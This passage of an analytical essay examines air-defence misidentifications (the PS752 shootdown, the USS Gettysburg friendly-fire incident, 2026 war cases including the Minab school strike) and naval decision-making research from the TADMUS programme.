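
The airliner therefore appeared to be southwest of the unit and flying northeast towards Tehran. As the Forensic Team pointed out, it would have seemed to come from the direction of Iraq, where the US bases were. The final report's figure of 105 degrees would give a displayed bearing of 248 degrees and a course of 54 degrees, which makes no practical difference.

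The text of the factual report gives the displayed course as 52 degrees, but Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publication Janes, noticed that the report's map gave 56. A constant error cannot turn the bearing by 107 degrees and the course by 103, so one of the figures must be imprecise or come from a slightly different moment. The later figure of 105 is halfway between 103 and 107, which may be a coincidence.

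The wrong setting turned the whole picture around the unit, which changed where the airliner seemed to have come from but not its distance, altitude or speed, or whether it was approaching. To fly straight at the unit from a bearing of 143 degrees, the airliner would have needed a course of 323, so its real course was 14 degrees off. On the display, a direct approach from 250 degrees would have needed a course of 70, and the displayed course of 56 was also 14 degrees off. The airliner really was flying almost straight towards the unit, closing on it at about 97% of its speed.

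This could still have had a large effect on how the operator read the contact. Suppose that one approaching contact in ten was hostile that night, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that an attacker was 100 times less likely than an airliner to appear on the airport's departure path. A contact seen there would have odds of 1 to 900 of being hostile, or about 0.1%. If an attacker was five times more likely than an airliner to come from the direction of Iraq, the same contact seen in the southwest would have odds of 5 to 9, or 36%. The wrong setting replaces strong evidence that the aircraft is harmless with moderate evidence that it is hostile. Even then, with these invented figures, the aircraft is more likely to be harmless, and the operator has yet to consider its speed and climb.

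### Why nothing looked wrong, and what could have shown the error

The error in direction was the same on every radar sweep, so the airliner moved smoothly across the display. Other aircraft would have been shifted by the same angle, with the distances between them unchanged. Looking at the screen again would only have made the operator more confident, as repeated replies through a misplaced range gate could have done on the Vincennes. To find the error, someone had to compare the display with a direction known from another source.

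Earlier departures could have provided that comparison. With the wrong setting, airliners leaving Tehran's international airport would have appeared to rise from a point southwest of the unit, while the real departure path looked empty. An operator who had watched a few of them would have had good reason to suspect the display. In Iran's account, the operator had little opportunity to do so. The Forensic Team's experts said that a unit on standby typically has its radar off, and the Tor switched to operation only seven minutes before it detected PS752.

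The flight plan could also have helped if the operator had matched it by time, because an airliner cleared for departure was due to appear at about the moment the unknown aircraft did. A search by direction would have misled the operator, because the display showed nothing where the airliner should have been. The airliner's absence was a clue, but a hard one to notice in 45 seconds while a supposed attacker was approaching.

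If the operator's message had got through, the coordination centre could have looked on its own displays for the reported target to the southwest. It should have found nothing there, but should have seen an airliner to the southeast that the unit had not reported. The centre might still have thought that the unit had detected an attacker the other radars had missed, especially as low-flying missiles are hard to see from a distance. But it would have had two conflicting pictures to compare, while the operator had only one. Software can make such comparisons automatically to check entered settings, as the section on display design discusses.

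It is less clear whether the transponder could have helped. The Iranian investigators reported that its signals were received properly, but did not say whether the Tor could receive them. If the Tor unit could not read civil codes, correct transmissions would not have helped its operator identify the aircraft as an airliner.

The altitude and speed readings did not depend on the setting. The aircraft was flying at a normal altitude and on a normal path for a departing airliner. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said three days later that the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile. PS752 was climbing, whereas cruise missiles usually fly low and fairly level. Experts consulted by the Forensic Team thought a Tor in good condition, properly used, should let its operator distinguish a cruise missile from a large airliner. They did not have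 this unit's readings, so they could describe only what such equipment normally shows.

The Iranian investigators also acknowledged that the misalignment was only one in a chain of four failures, along with the message that did not get through, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. In their view, the launch would not have happened if any one of the four had been absent. The misalignment helps explain the wrong identification, but not why the message failed or why the operator fired without an answer.

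### Canada's forensic analysis

The dead included 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents of Canada. Canada set up its own team of analysts, the Forensic Examination and Assessment Team, which could use classified intelligence but had no access to the missile unit or its crew. The team's report, the Government of Canada's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, came out in June 2021. The team concluded that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. According to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned*, it found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown.

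The team thus accepted the core of Iran's account, that the shootdown was a misidentification, but disputed the explanation. Its experts considered an error of 105 degrees conceivable. Crews normally power down a Tor before moving it by trailer, and it can then lose its orientation, so the operator has to make sure it is aligned with north after restarting it. But the vehicle would probably have moved 100 metres under its own power, and such systems do not usually need realignment after a short drive. The team found no information that confirmed either version.

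The team also doubted that the unit had been on standby for more than an hour. Iran had repeatedly stated that its air defences were on high alert, and a unit ready to fire at an unidentified aircraft within 45 seconds does not seem to have been relaxed. It called this part of Iran's explanation "significantly lacking in credibility".

These details affect who was responsible. If the error began at 4:54 and the radar was off until 6:07, nobody had much chance to notice it on the display. But if it began when the unit arrived at around midnight, and the radar was on for much of the night, then the unit showed aircraft in the wrong places for hours and nobody corrected it, which would make the failure much more one of supervision. Iran's version puts the least blame on the unit's commanders, which does not make it false but is a good reason to ask for the records.

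The Forensic Team thought the unit's immediate command should have noticed the misalignment. Military experts told the team that this command would have been responsible for overseeing the unit and making sure it knew what else was in the air. The team also judged that the misalignment alone should not have led to a launch, because the Tor's own equipment and a working command system should have allowed the operator to identify the airliner.

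This judgement is about how a competent air-defence force works, but the Guards may not have worked that way that night. The team could not establish whether the Tor belonged to a larger battery, or where the coordination centre stood in the chain of command. Its case against the commanders is therefore strongest on what they should have done. When the report appeared, Canada's Prime Minister went further and held Iran's civilian and military authorities "fully responsible" through their decisions, actions and omissions.

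### One operator or a chain of command

Canada's ministers had already rejected Iran's final report within days of its completion, saying in the Government of Canada's *Canada confirms receipt of Iran’s Accident Investigation Final Report* (2021) that it had "no hard facts or evidence". The Forensic Team later objected more specifically that Iran had not shown what steps the operator took to check whether the aircraft was civilian, and had given no information about the operator's training or supervision. Iran's investigators had treated the actions of everyone in the military except the operator as outside their scope.

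The victims' families carried out their own investigation. Their association's report, PS752 Justice (2023), examines the Tor's IFF equipment, its data recorders, and the decision to keep the airspace open. The families argue that the authorities knew how to protect airliners during a conflict and chose not to that morning.

The Iranian authorities recognised the danger of misidentification near the Iraqi border, where they considered the airspace high-risk and cleared it of civil traffic, though only about three hours after the missile attack. They evidently thought new clearance rules would be enough to protect flights around Tehran. Closing the airspace there would have protected PS752 from a wrong setting, a failed message and an operator who broke the rules, even if nobody knew about these problems.

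The question of who decided to keep the airspace open is also awkward for the investigation. Iranian regulations make the Civil Aviation Organization, which includes the accident investigation board, responsible for closing the airspace in a conflict, with the cabinet's approval. In March 2020 the board's head, Hassan Rezaeifar, told a victim's husband by telephone that the Supreme National Security Council had been responsible for keeping the airspace open. If so, the investigators would have had to criticise either their own organisation or one of the most powerful bodies in the state.

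Iran replies that a safety investigation is not supposed to assign blame. The factual report argues that people who fear punishment will hide information, and that punishing individuals leaves the causes of their mistakes in place, so others can repeat them. This view is standard among accident investigators, and it is sound. But it is also a strong argument for examining training, supervision and command, since those causes would outlast any one operator. The investigators wrote that the military had since dealt with every link in the chain of events and that a repetition was now improbable, but the factual report does not describe the measures, so outsiders cannot judge them.

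Iran's account also does not explain why the rule against firing without contact did not prevent the launch. The operator may have broken the rule in panic or taken silence as permission, or commanders may have relaxed it in practice when they expected an American attack. All three possibilities fit the published times equally well. Only the third would shift much of the responsibility for the launch itself from the operator to the commanders, and testing it would require the orders the unit received that night.

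### Where the legal cases stand

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two cases against Iran. The first began in July 2023 with the *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (International Court of Justice, 2023). Iran raised preliminary objections, and PS752 Justice records that the four states answered them on 16 May 2025.

The second case began in January 2024 before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. The states accuse Iran of violating the Chicago Convention. Iran objected that the Council had no jurisdiction, but the Council rejected its objections on 17 March 2025, according to a press release from the International Court of Justice (2025). Iran appealed to the court a month later. The four states filed their written response to the appeal on 27 March 2026, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's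 *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026).

As of late 2026, neither the International Court of Justice nor the ICAO Council has ruled on who was responsible for the shootdown. Iran's appeal to the Court concerns only whether the Council may hear the case. In the appeal, Iran again states that its military shot the aircraft down "in error" during a period of heightened alert (International Court of Justice, 2025). The parties therefore agree on what happened to the aircraft, but a ruling on the merits would have to address the much harder question of what Iran's authorities should have done to prevent the shootdown.

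### How far to trust the account

Foreign investigators had little opportunity to check Iran's findings. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002*, Annex 13 entitled Canada only to appoint an expert to receive factual information that Iran released and monitor the investigation's progress. CTV News reports that Iran prevented Canadian and Ukrainian investigators from fully examining the crash site, and that a Canadian report accuses Iran of bulldozing it.

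Some of the account does not depend on Iran's word alone. Receivers outside the government's control can pick up ADS-B broadcasts, so Iran could not easily have invented the flight path or the time the signals stopped. Iran also admitted, against its own interest and after three days of denial, that its forces had fired. Iranian missiles almost certainly brought down an airliner that was flying normally.

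The shootdown was much more likely a mistake than a deliberate attack. Canada had classified intelligence and a strong motive to expose a deliberate attack, but it found no evidence of one. This is better evidence of a mistake than Iran's own statement, but it isn't proof, because intelligence agencies may have missed the relevant orders.

The direction error is less certain, because Iran supplied all the figures for what the display showed. The error would explain why an ordinary departure could look like an attack from Iraq, and the bearings agree to within a few degrees. But anyone who knew the airliner's true position could have calculated a false bearing by adding 107 degrees, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the display was wrong. The misalignment may well have happened, but the 100-metre move and the hour on standby are doubtful, and what the commanders knew remains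 mostly unknown.

Iran's admission of error may also have been partly self-serving. Blaming a single operator was embarrassing, but it avoided the more damaging possibility that the command system had failed. The Vincennes investigators also belonged to the armed forces they were investigating, but they published enough recorded data for outsiders to challenge their conclusions. Iran's factual report gives the time, to the second, when the operator detected the target and refers to recorded information about the failed message, so at least some recordings existed. Releasing them could show when the bearings first went wrong and how long the radar had been on.

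ICAO has since adopted an amendment to Annex 13 that addresses conflicts of interest in accident investigations. The families' association campaigned for the amendment, which takes effect on 23 November 2028.

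## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and misidentifications in the 2026 Iran war

In Iran's account of PS752, a missile operator trusted a misaligned display. The crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake in December 2024. They mistook two US Navy jets for missiles, partly because they did not know that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was failing.

The ship fired on the jets at about 2325 GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea). The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed another Super Hornet. In December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page investigation overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh. It is heavily redacted, but Marine Corps Times and other outlets have quoted it at length.

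### A cruiser new to the group

The Gettysburg has the Aegis combat system, as the Vincennes did. It coordinated air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy cut group training at sea from a planned ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships. "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," one member of the strike group's staff told investigators.

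The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later, the carrier launched its first strikes against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strikes, and the watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. A separate air-defence briefing by the carrier's air wing did not reach all the units involved.

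The Houthis fired back sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he called his superiors with his concerns. By then, even an operator who had studied the original plan would have had a poor idea of which aircraft were still in the air.

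### From "unknown" to "missile"

The watch in the Gettysburg's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about a malfunction in the ship's IFF system, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Observers on the ship also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

These two beliefs were much more dangerous together than either was alone. An unknown contact near a carrier that is still recovering aircraft may well be a friendly aircraft whose reply did not get through. But once all the friendly aircraft have landed, almost anything still flying towards the ships must be an enemy. The mistaken report that the aircraft were back therefore raised the apparent base rate of enemies among unknown contacts.

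The poor handover also changed how much the missing replies seemed to mean. Suppose, for illustration, that one contact in ten is a missile, that missiles never reply to IFF, and that 2% of friendly jets fail to reply when the equipment is working. A silent contact then has an 85% chance of being a missile. If the ship's equipment also loses half of all replies, 51% of friendly jets appear silent, and the chance falls to 18%. An operator who knows about the fault should therefore be much less confident that a silent contact is a missile than one who does not, although both see the same screen.

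The real faults were more varied. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on several that operators described to them. Sometimes the display showed stale IFF data. At other times it did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, so a friendly jet could reply correctly and still appear not to have replied. The system also failed to match IFF replies with tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The faults were intermittent, which made them harder to allow for, because a system that worked an hour ago seems trustworthy.

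The crew had good reason to expect cruise missiles. The ship had been fending off drones and missiles shortly before, and Business Insider reports some confusion over whether the attack had ended. A jet coming in to land also descends towards the carrier, as an anti-ship missile would. It should normally be much slower, but the press accounts do not give the speeds and altitudes that the Gettysburg recorded. Unlike in the Vincennes case, outsiders therefore can't compare the crew's beliefs with the ship's data.

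### Evidence that the jets were friendly

The investigators found that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, but doesn't list them.

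Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, before the Navy published anything, and relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story. According to Eyer, at least one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet that the ship later shot down. The ship then switched off much of its radar coverage to protect its helicopter, which it was preparing to land. When the radar picked up the jet again, someone identified it as an incoming missile.

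If this is right, the crew had the correct identification and lost it along with the track. A reply identifies an aircraft only as long as the system or an operator can connect it with the contact now on the screen, and a contact that disappears and comes back may get a new track with no history. The operator who had seen the reply could have connected the two, but only by realising that the new "missile" was the same jet.

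Eyer also describes an operator who recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The message got stuck in the ship's computer. On the carrier, someone announced over the air-defence radio circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to act.

The table separates what press reports attribute to the Navy's investigation from what rests on Eyer's sources.

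| Possible source of the right answer | What the investigation found | What Eyer adds |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults, unknown to the operators on duty | One valid Mode 5 reply before the helicopter landed |
| Link 16 | An outage of about three hours that evening, and degraded performance for weeks | The jet was reportedly not transmitting on the link |
| CEC | IFF replies not matching its tracks | The network was down, and the ship had not reported it |
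| The ship's radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the launches | The jet reappeared as a "missile" |
| Early-warning aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar | Nothing further |
| The jet's own radar emissions | Not mentioned in press reports | An operator recognised them, but the message got stuck |
| People on the carrier | A legal officer saw friendly symbols on a supposed missile | Someone called the jet friendly by radio |

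Several parts of Eyer's account match the later investigation, including the helicopter landing, the IFF trouble and problems with Link 16's position messages. These matches make the sources more credible in general, but they don't confirm the two details that would matter most, the valid Mode 5 reply and the stuck message from the other operator.

### Two missiles and a third target

The crew of the first jet saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was going after a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected. The second crew saw the explosion and another launch. They considered ejecting, but the pilot used the afterburners to try to outrun the missile. The missile's motor burned out, and the crew estimated that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

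At 2325 the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

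The investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. This was possible, but the ship launched both missiles between 2325 and 2326, so anyone outside it had roughly a minute to understand the first report, work out which ship was firing and get an order through. The five-minute delay shows how poorly the group was communicating, but an order given in the fifth minute would have come too late for either jet.

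The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. This may be the most useful part of the night for studying the error, because the same crew, with the same equipment and expectations, held back. An operator may have recognised the aircraft, the radio call may have got through, or the aircraft may have landed or moved out of the way. The press accounts do not explain which of these happened, and they differ on how close the ship came to firing. Task & Purpose writes only that the ship "tracked" the third aircraft.

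### Training or equipment

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to three human problems: a lack of joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a superior is making a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16.

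The fuller report gives equipment a much larger role. Its conclusion about the captain's decision lists the poor condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 before the crew's lack of proficiency. The investigators also blamed "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working properly. On the day of the release, Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing deficiencies in Aegis. The Aviationist nevertheless writes that no mechanical failures contributed, and then lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. The article may mean that the missiles and the aircraft worked normally, but a reader could easily conclude that the equipment was sound.

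The Navy's emphasis on people is defensible. Equipment often fails at sea, and a crew that knows its IFF is unreliable can ask the carrier which aircraft are still out or insist on a second source before firing. The investigators held that the captain could have understood and mitigated the deficiencies. By this argument, the decisive failure was that the crew did not pass information about the faults up the chain of command or to the next watch.

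Eyer's account challenges that argument. He writes that the Navy delivered the ship's software with serious faults it had not disclosed to the crew, and that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from electronic warfare operators tended to get stuck in it. Anyone on the ship could have noticed that IFF kept breaking down, but it would have been much harder to realise that one piece of software could block three apparently separate ways of recognising a friend. An officer who checks all three and finds nothing seems to have three reasons to think the contact is hostile, when a single fault may explain all of them.

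The same fault could also have disabled a safeguard. According to Eyer, an Aegis cruiser automatically challenges its target before any launch and cannot fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. If replies did not get through, this final check would have failed because it depended on the same missing reply as the original label. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had the same weakness.

Training alone cannot correct a fleet-wide software fault, and the Gettysburg's crew would not have learned from better software that jets were still in the air. The Navy has since worked on both problems, and officers described 15 new training initiatives. The Navy's summary is misleading mainly because anyone who read nothing else would conclude that the crew had reliable equipment and failed to use it.

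### Who was responsible

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology.

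This verdict is much harsher than the one on Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, whose decision Fogarty judged prudent, although 290 people died in that case and nobody died in this one. The difference is partly due to the standards used. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted sensibly on the information people gave him. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision by the "totality of information available", which seems to include evidence that others had but never passed on. Rogers would probably have done badly by that standard too, since his ship's own data showed the airliner climbing.

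Judging a captain by everything known aboard the ship makes sense if the aim is to hold someone responsible for the whole crew. It is less useful for explaining why the captain fired, because he could act only on the information that reached him.

The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025, at the end of what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. Officials say they have disciplined those responsible but will not say whom or how. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group.

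### Three F-15Es and an F-16

Two more cases of US aircraft lost to friendly forces come from the war with Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Much less is known about either.

In March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) also reports that three F-15s were lost to friendly fire in the first weeks of the war. Neither account explains how the Kuwaiti crews identified the jets, what their displays showed or whether the jets' transponders were working. The reports give no evidence that software mislabelled the aircraft or that IFF failed, although the Patriot cases of 2003 might suggest either explanation.

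In the second case, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman, on 4 December 2026, and an uncrewed American boat rescued him. The next day, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) cited people familiar with the initial review who blamed another American fighter. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory involved a second F-16 and their other theory involved an Iranian air-defence missile.

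US Central Command gave its first public explanation on 6 December. Its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It added that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces in the area, and that a full investigation was under way.

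Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would from now on use "incorrect targeting" as its name for friendly fire, meaning any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units. The term therefore doesn't identify a cause. It would cover a pilot mistaking the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft, but also a pilot correctly identifying a drone and firing a missile that then locked onto the F-16, which would involve no misidentification. Central Command has not said which happened, or even whether anything hit the jet.

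Iran's military has called the loss a "misidentification", but it has an obvious interest in blaming American mistakes and no access to the pilots. Iranian accounts also conflict. The armed forces said another F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, while the semi-official Mehr news agency gave a different version. As of 6 December 2026, the most that can be said with some confidence is that US commanders believe one of their own aircraft was responsible.

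### The school in Minab

In the worst reported case of the war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) links the strike to Maven, a military targeting system that uses AI, made by the American software company Palantir. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

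If the reports about outdated intelligence are correct, this would be an error of human-entered context. Somebody recorded what a place was used for, and nobody updated the record when that use changed. Such an error is hard for users of a targeting system to notice because new images can confirm that a building stands at the recorded coordinates without showing who is in it. The software may also present the old description with the same confidence as a recent one. Unlike an aircraft, a building can't answer a radio call or change course, so waiting adds no evidence unless someone looks for it.

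Maven reportedly helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that on each target, since many can work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets long before. But the pace would make it harder to check the age of every record, which is one reason to take the claim of over-reliance seriously.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This could be true even if the officials are right about the data, because software can work as designed while processing an outdated record. It would be more useful to know whether Maven showed its users how old the information was.

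Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His statement that a human decides addresses who has authority, but leaves open what the person who approved the strike saw and whether anything on the screen could have made them doubt it.

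Minab is therefore only a possible example of stale data leading an AI-enabled system and its users to the same wrong identification. To confirm that this happened, investigators would have to publish when someone last checked the record, what Maven displayed, and whether the ignored warnings reached the person who approved the strike. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the software made the error, whether it passed on an old one, or whether people would have made the same decision without it.

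### The limits of incident investigations

The Gettysburg investigators already knew that the contacts were jets, so the clues pointing to jets stood out. The operators saw the same clues among many others, on a night when some contacts were missiles. A fairer test would show experienced crews the recorded displays from several such nights without telling them which contacts were friendly. If most of them also called the jets missiles, that would greatly weaken the claim that the Gettysburg's crew had enough information.

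Investigators may also have a stake in the result. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Navy had begun three reviews of the Gettysburg shootdown, all run by the Navy itself. Internal investigators have access and expertise that outsiders lack, but they can protect their colleagues. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found serious flaws in an Army investigation of a friendly-fire death in the 1991 Gulf War. The investigators had cleared Army officers without trying to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire.

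Wikoff's admission deserves more trust than most official statements because it went against his own interest. The Navy's summary left out faults that the Navy was paying to fix, so it deserves less trust than most. Eyer is independent of the investigation but not neutral. He is a former cruiser captain who complained that the Navy prefers to blame a single commanding officer, and his account stresses everyone else's failures.

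Witnesses can also share a false memory. Several from the Vincennes remembered the same wrong altitude, and accounts of the Gettysburg case could have merged in a similar way. One pilot's description of the ejection, written for squadron mates, appeared on social media, and the investigators reprinted it. Anyone who read it before giving evidence might have absorbed some of its details. Sources that agree also may not be independent. The Aviationist reports that the second missile missed by 100 feet. This fits the crew's estimate of one or two aircraft lengths, since a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, but the figure may just be that estimate converted into feet.

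The most serious limit is that investigators study the night when something went wrong and not the nights when the same conditions did no harm. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. No other press report quoted here gives that figure, so it should be treated with caution. If it is right, the crew must have worked through dozens of breakdowns without firing at a friendly aircraft. The fault still helps explain why the jets appeared as unknown, but it can't explain by itself why the crew fired that night. Neither can fatigue, noise or the expectation of attack, because they were probably common in the Red Sea.

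To estimate how much a fault raises the risk, researchers would need to know how often crews correctly identified friendly aircraft with and without the fault. They would also need to count the mistakes that did no damage. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship fired at an American drone over the Red Sea and missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned. If the crew had noticed the error before firing, it might never have appeared in any public record.

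## Interviews and simulator studies with naval crews

On 6 October 1988, three months after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Paul Slovic testified about the incident to the House Armed Services Committee. Nisbett said that the captain and crew had suffered from "expectancy bias", according to Utne Reader's *How Missed Details Led to the USS Vincennes Incident*. This bias leads people to see what they expect to see, and is close to what the Navy's investigators had called "scenario fulfillment".

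The Navy then set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), to learn how stress affects such decisions and how to limit its effects. Researchers interviewed officers about difficult encounters and ran experienced crews through simulated ones. The interviews included encounters in which a contact looked dangerous but nobody fired, which shootdown investigations leave out.

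### How officers size up a contact

In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) analysed 183 decisions from 14 incidents described in interviews with 31 experienced Aegis personnel. Of these decisions, 103 were about what was going on, such as what a contact was or what its pilot intended. When officers chose an action, they compared several options in only 5% of cases, or about four decisions if the other 80 were all about actions.

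Officers made all 103 assessments by either feature matching or story building. In feature matching, they compared the contact with kinds of events they already knew. When nothing familiar fitted, they used story building, looking for an explanation that would tie the facts together. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that feature matching made up 87% of this activity and story building 12%.

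The psychologist Gary Klein, whose company carried out the interviews, explains such results with a model called recognition-primed decision making, which came from earlier interviews with fire commanders. Klein (1993) recalls in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that the researchers had expected commanders under pressure to compare perhaps two options, but the commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared any. According to the model, experienced people recognise a situation as a familiar type. They then know which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and how people usually respond. If the stakes are high, they imagine carrying out the usual response and change it if they foresee a problem. If events don't go as expected, they reassess the situation.

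In one of the incidents, in the Gulf in 1988, two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and circled the end of their runway, coming closer with each circle to an American cruiser and the unarmed flagship it was escorting. According to Klein, the cruiser was the Vincennes itself. The leading fighter then locked its fire-control radar onto one of the ships. This was a hostile act, and the captain could have fired. But he could not imagine why pilots planning an attack would make themselves so conspicuous, or waste radars that Iran was struggling to maintain, whereas harassment explained everything they did. He jammed the radar lock, sent warnings, told the crew to watch for the turn that follows a missile launch, and decided how close he would let the fighters come. The fighters eventually left.

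The captain's story was plausible, and he had also prepared for the chance that it was wrong. Klein still admits that nobody can say whether holding fire was the right decision, because the captain avoided an incident by accepting more risk.

How accurately people recognize a situation depends on their experience with similar ones, and the crews in the Gulf had hardly any practice in challenging airliners. They also had little chance to correct a wrong impression. Unlike a fire commander, who sees whether the roof holds, an officer may never learn what the pilot of a departing aircraft intended.

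Klein thinks that weighing the likelihood and severity of each outcome in a formal decision analysis is irrelevant to what the captain was trying to do. He is probably right about how captains think. But probability is useful for checking their conclusions, because a story can explain every fact and still be unlikely. For example, heavy airliner traffic on a route makes it less likely that an aircraft there is attacking, without making the story of an attack any less plausible.

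### Biased perception or bad information

Klein rejects the explanation Nisbett gave to Congress. He points out that the altitude readout on the Vincennes was one four-digit number among many and did not show a trend. By some estimates, an operator had to watch it for five to ten seconds to see whether an aircraft was climbing, while listening to a different voice channel in each ear. In Klein's view, the captain reasoned sensibly from wrong information, comparing stories as in the F-4 incident. An attacking fighter would explain the military code, the unanswered warnings, the take-off during a gunfight and the reported descent, while an airliner seemed to explain none of them.

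This account fits Captain Rogers much better than it fits the people reporting to him. Rogers heard about the descent from others, whereas the coordinator and the air-warfare adviser had correct altitudes on their own consoles. A single reading above 12,000 feet would have cast doubt on reports of a much lower altitude, so they did not need to work out a trend. Those reports went on for 20 to 30 seconds, long enough for the five-to-ten-second check Klein describes.

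Klein also thinks the ship would probably have fired even if the crew had read the altitude correctly. That is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which the apparent descent helped make the attack story convincing.

The two explanations partly overlap. Someone who builds a story has to decide which reports to check, and is unlikely to check one that fits. The adviser accepted the report of a descent in this way. Nisbett could describe that as expectancy bias and Klein as a sensible use of a trusted source.

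Their disagreement was part of a wider one about whether the biases psychologists find in laboratories matter among experienced people. Klein argued that they rarely do. In a review of about 450 decisions by firefighters, pilots and nurses, the decision makers admitted 25 wrong choices, and 21 of them were due to inexperience. But this method finds only mistakes that people recognise, so an operator who sincerely remembers a descent would not report a mistake. Daniel Kahneman, a founder of the research on biases, admired Klein's work but wrote on Edge that Klein "dislikes the very word 'bias'".

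Simulator runs gave some support to both sides. Hutchins and Kowalski, in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, reported early results from tests of crews with the Navy's existing equipment. According to a summary by Morrison and colleagues, experienced officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. A better display might prevent these memory failures. But some officers also kept their first assessment of a contact regardless of later information, or judged it by old intelligence and unrelated events. The summary does not give the frequency of each error, but it shows that errors very like those on the Vincennes can occur without a real battle.

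### The prototype display

The TADMUS team designed a display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who work together to direct the ship's defence. It had several parts:

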